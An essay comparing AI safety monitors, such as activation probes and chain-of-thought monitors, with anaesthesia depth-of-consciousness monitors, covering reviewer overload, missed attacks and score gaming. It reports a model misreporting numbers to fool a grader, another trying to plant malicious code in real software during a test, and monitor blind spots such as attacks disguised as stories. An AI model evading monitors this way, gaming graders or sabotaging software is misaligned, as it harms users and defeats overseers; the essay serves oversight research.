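In the Michigan system, anaesthetists had to enter a reason to suspend the alerts. This is worth copying, because it would give an AI company a record of how often its staff dismiss alarms and why.

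### How people respond to AI alarms

Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then review about 50 of the transcripts, or one in 2,000. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the coding agents' internal runs went to review. These monitors are not necessarily activation probes, but any monitor that raises flags this often would have the same shortage of reviewers.

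Suppose 100 of a week's 100,000 flags are serious. Fifty flags picked at random would include a serious one about once every 20 weeks. A good filter would catch many more, but it would then make nearly all the decisions. To check it, reviewers would also have to read some of the flags it discards. If they read 50 discarded flags at random and found nothing serious, up to 6% of the discards, or nearly 6,000 a week, could still be serious.

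Several papers describe how reviewers may fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) predicts that people will trust automated results too much and approve requests by reflex after seeing many of them, and warns that this can happen long before anything visibly goes wrong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) looks at coding agents that must ask a person before taking risky actions. If the agent asks too often, people approve everything, and if it asks too rarely, something harmful gets through. The paper therefore treats human attention as a limited resource to use where it does the most good.

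*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes having an AI detector flag possible failures and a human auditor confirm or dismiss each one, because AI can be unreliable at judging context. This works only if the auditor would sometimes disagree with the detector.

No published study seems to have measured how often reviewers rely too much on a probe and accept a wrong result, or how often they dismiss a correct one. Gao says his tests left out the burden of human review.

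peralice's experience shows how someone can nearly dismiss a correct flag. An automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, but the model's own account sounded so honest that peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. On closer reading, the model had misreported numbers in its own code. An anaesthetist who sees a high BIS in a patient with steady vital signs faces a similar choice, and will usually be right to suspect a false alarm.

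Developers could measure this kind of error directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known mistakes in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. Anaesthetists can't do the equivalent, since they would have to wake a patient on purpose. The test needs a fair number of planted mistakes, because a reviewer who caught 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of such mistakes. The paper also recommends that nobody review work whose approval benefits them, which would rule out an engineer whose deadline depends on the agent.

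### Silence is weak evidence of safety

The more attacks a monitor misses, the less reassuring its silence should be. The rolling probe missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories. If it gives false alarms on 0.7% of harmless requests, and 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks of this kind, it stays silent on 42 attacks and about 9,831 harmless requests. The chance that a request is an attack falls from one in 100 before the check to one in 235 among the requests that pass, a reduction of only a little more than half.

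*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, says that all known methods of AI oversight let some misbehaviour go unnoticed. Anaesthetists have clearer evidence that a monitor can miss what it is meant to detect, because Schuller's volunteers were fully conscious while their scores were in the range for surgery.

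UK AISI's practice is a good example to follow. It adjusted a monitor that detects cheating several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. It still reports the monitor's count as a lower bound on how often models tried to cheat.

A monitor's name can lead people to trust it too much. Berger-Estilita and colleagues recall that EEG monitors were at times promoted as detectors of consciousness, which raised expectations that no index could meet. The name "deception probe" can lead to the same mistake. The probe detects activations that resemble those in its training examples of deception, so it may miss a new kind of deception that produces different activations.

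### What openness would have changed

Wang and colleagues argue that BIS earned clinicians' trust through randomised trials even though its formula was secret. But they think the secrecy meant clinicians had to discover through use weaknesses they might have predicted from the formula, such as the effects of ketamine, muscle activity and burst suppression in older patients. They conclude that new AI tools should have both outcome trials and a calculation that people can inspect.

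The first part of this history gives BIS too much credit. Hospitals were buying the monitor years before the B-Aware trial was published in 2004, and later trials found no advantage over an alarm based on dose. Marketing and habit must explain some of the trust in BIS. An AI company can't assume that its monitor has been validated just because it is widely used.

The second part is more convincing, but openness alone would not have been enough. Rampil had already written in his 1998 primer that BIS used a ratio of fast to medium brain waves under light sedation. Anyone who knew that forehead muscles produce most of the fast activity could have predicted that paralysis would lower the score. Messner's team tested this five years later. The full formula might have prompted the experiment sooner and suggested how far the score would fall, but the experiment would still have been necessary. Other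 errors depend on facts about patients that no formula contains, such as how dementia changes the EEG.

An open calculation lets engineers predict some of an AI probe's failures but not others. An engineer can work out from the formula for a probe that averages over all tokens that a long document will dilute a short attack. But nobody can tell from a list of 4,096 weights that a threshold from one set of prompts will fail on another, so Tsatsos had to run the test despite having every weight.

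Showing users the signal behind an alarm is easier. A linear probe's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each token, so a reviewer could see which words raised it. In the invented four-token request, two thirds of the score came from the third token. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the request is harmful.

More elaborate explanations need their own tests. Wang and colleagues describe a comparison of several models that predicted deaths in intensive care, in which the models' explanations often conflicted with one another and with medical knowledge, even where the predictions were good. LIME, a popular explanation method, can give a different explanation for the same prediction each time it runs. No prospective trial has shown that adding explanations to such a prediction tool helps patients.

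Companies also have a reason to keep some details secret, since an attacker who knows exactly how a monitor works may be able to evade it more easily. To limit that risk, they could give the calculation and test data to independent auditors without publishing them. Aspect's secrecy protected a product, and medicine gained little from it. Access to raw signals is still a problem in anaesthesia. *Artificial intelligence and EEG during anesthesia* reports that makers' proprietary data formats make large EEG studies harder.

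### Keep the score from becoming a target

The dosing trials give this rule some support. In ENGAGES-Canada, anaesthetists cut burst suppression by two thirds but delirium stayed the same, which suggests that a score can predict harm without being worth changing for its own sake. However, the Balanced sub-study found less delirium with a higher BIS target.

Relying on a single score is riskier with AI than in anaesthesia, because a patient does not adapt to the monitor, while a trained model may come to score well without behaving better.

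The published warnings mostly concern a model's written reasoning, not its activations, so the support is indirect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* says that the ability to monitor this reasoning may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) allows that supervising each step of a model's reasoning during training might be the right approach, even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor. A company that does this would need another check that played no part in the training.

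### Where patients and AI systems differ

Investigators can copy an AI system and run it again to find out what went wrong, but they cannot put a patient through the same awareness episode again. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the situation in simulation and studied what the model did and how it reasoned (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

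The replays also had a weakness, because the people in them really were simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real.

Developers can read every internal value of an AI model, whereas scalp electrodes miss most of the brain and pick up muscle activity. A probe that reads those values can still learn the wrong thing from its training data, such as how to detect alarming words instead of harmful requests.

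Anaesthetists can ask patients afterwards what they remember. The Brice interview is imperfect, but it gave the awareness trials an outcome to count. Asking an AI system is less reliable. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor can do better when it also reads the model's reasoning about follow-up questions. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

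How well an AI monitor can be checked depends on what it is meant to detect. Security experts can read a request and judge whether it asks for help with a cyberattack, so a misuse probe can be checked against a firmer standard than BIS could. The standard for a probe that looks for hidden aims is much weaker, because no interview or later event reliably shows what a model was trying to do.

Researchers can partly get round this by training a model to have bad aims and checking whether their tests expose it. The model's true state is known in advance, as it was for Schuller's paralysed volunteers. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from deliberately misaligned ones such as "Hacker-Opus".

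Evidence about AI also goes out of date sooner. A probe study from two years ago may describe models that nobody uses any more, whereas the brains that BIS monitors work as they did in 1996, even though its software has changed. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

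### The case against the comparison

A sceptic could say that the two kinds of monitor have little in common beyond a number and a threshold. BIS estimates the state of the brain from faint voltages on the skin, whereas a probe reads exact values inside a system that engineers built and can retrain. Patients don't try to fool the monitor, and ketamine has no counterpart in software. The sceptic could also say that textbooks on diagnostic tests already cover the lessons that do carry over, such as checking a threshold in each population, so AI developers could learn them without reading about anaesthesia.

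BIS's error rates can't be used to estimate a probe's, and AI studies are now the better guide to thresholds. Anaesthesia is more useful for questions that statistical theory can't answer and AI developers haven't yet studied. Few people would have guessed that BIS could reduce awareness in one trial while in another its readings were no better than chance at identifying the patients who became aware. Statistical theory also doesn't predict that anaesthetists will leave alarms at their default settings for years. AI companies would need the comparison much less if they ran their own outcome trials.

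### The case for a single score

Speed and cost are the best arguments for reducing a model's activity to one number. Kramár and colleagues point out that having a comparably capable model check every request could double the cost of the service. A probe avoids nearly all of the extra cost. Gao found that copying out the activations a probe needs added no detectable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight, not counting the probe's own calculation.

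A single score also gives a clear trigger. Once a company has fixed the threshold, anyone with the same cases can count its misses and false alarms, and staff can't quietly apply a looser standard on a busy day. A reviewer's general impression of a complicated display is harder to test. Richer displays also aren't always more accurate, as the conscious patients with the alpha-delta pattern showed.

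The volume of traffic makes some kind of automatic score unavoidable. Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags represent one or two of every thousand transcripts, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, too many for people to read even a summary of each. Kramár and colleagues' combined system uses the score to settle the clear cases, where it works best, and one version cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

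These arguments are much weaker for rare, serious decisions, such as whether to release a new model. A company then has days or weeks to compare several kinds of evidence, so it gains nothing from a probe's speed.
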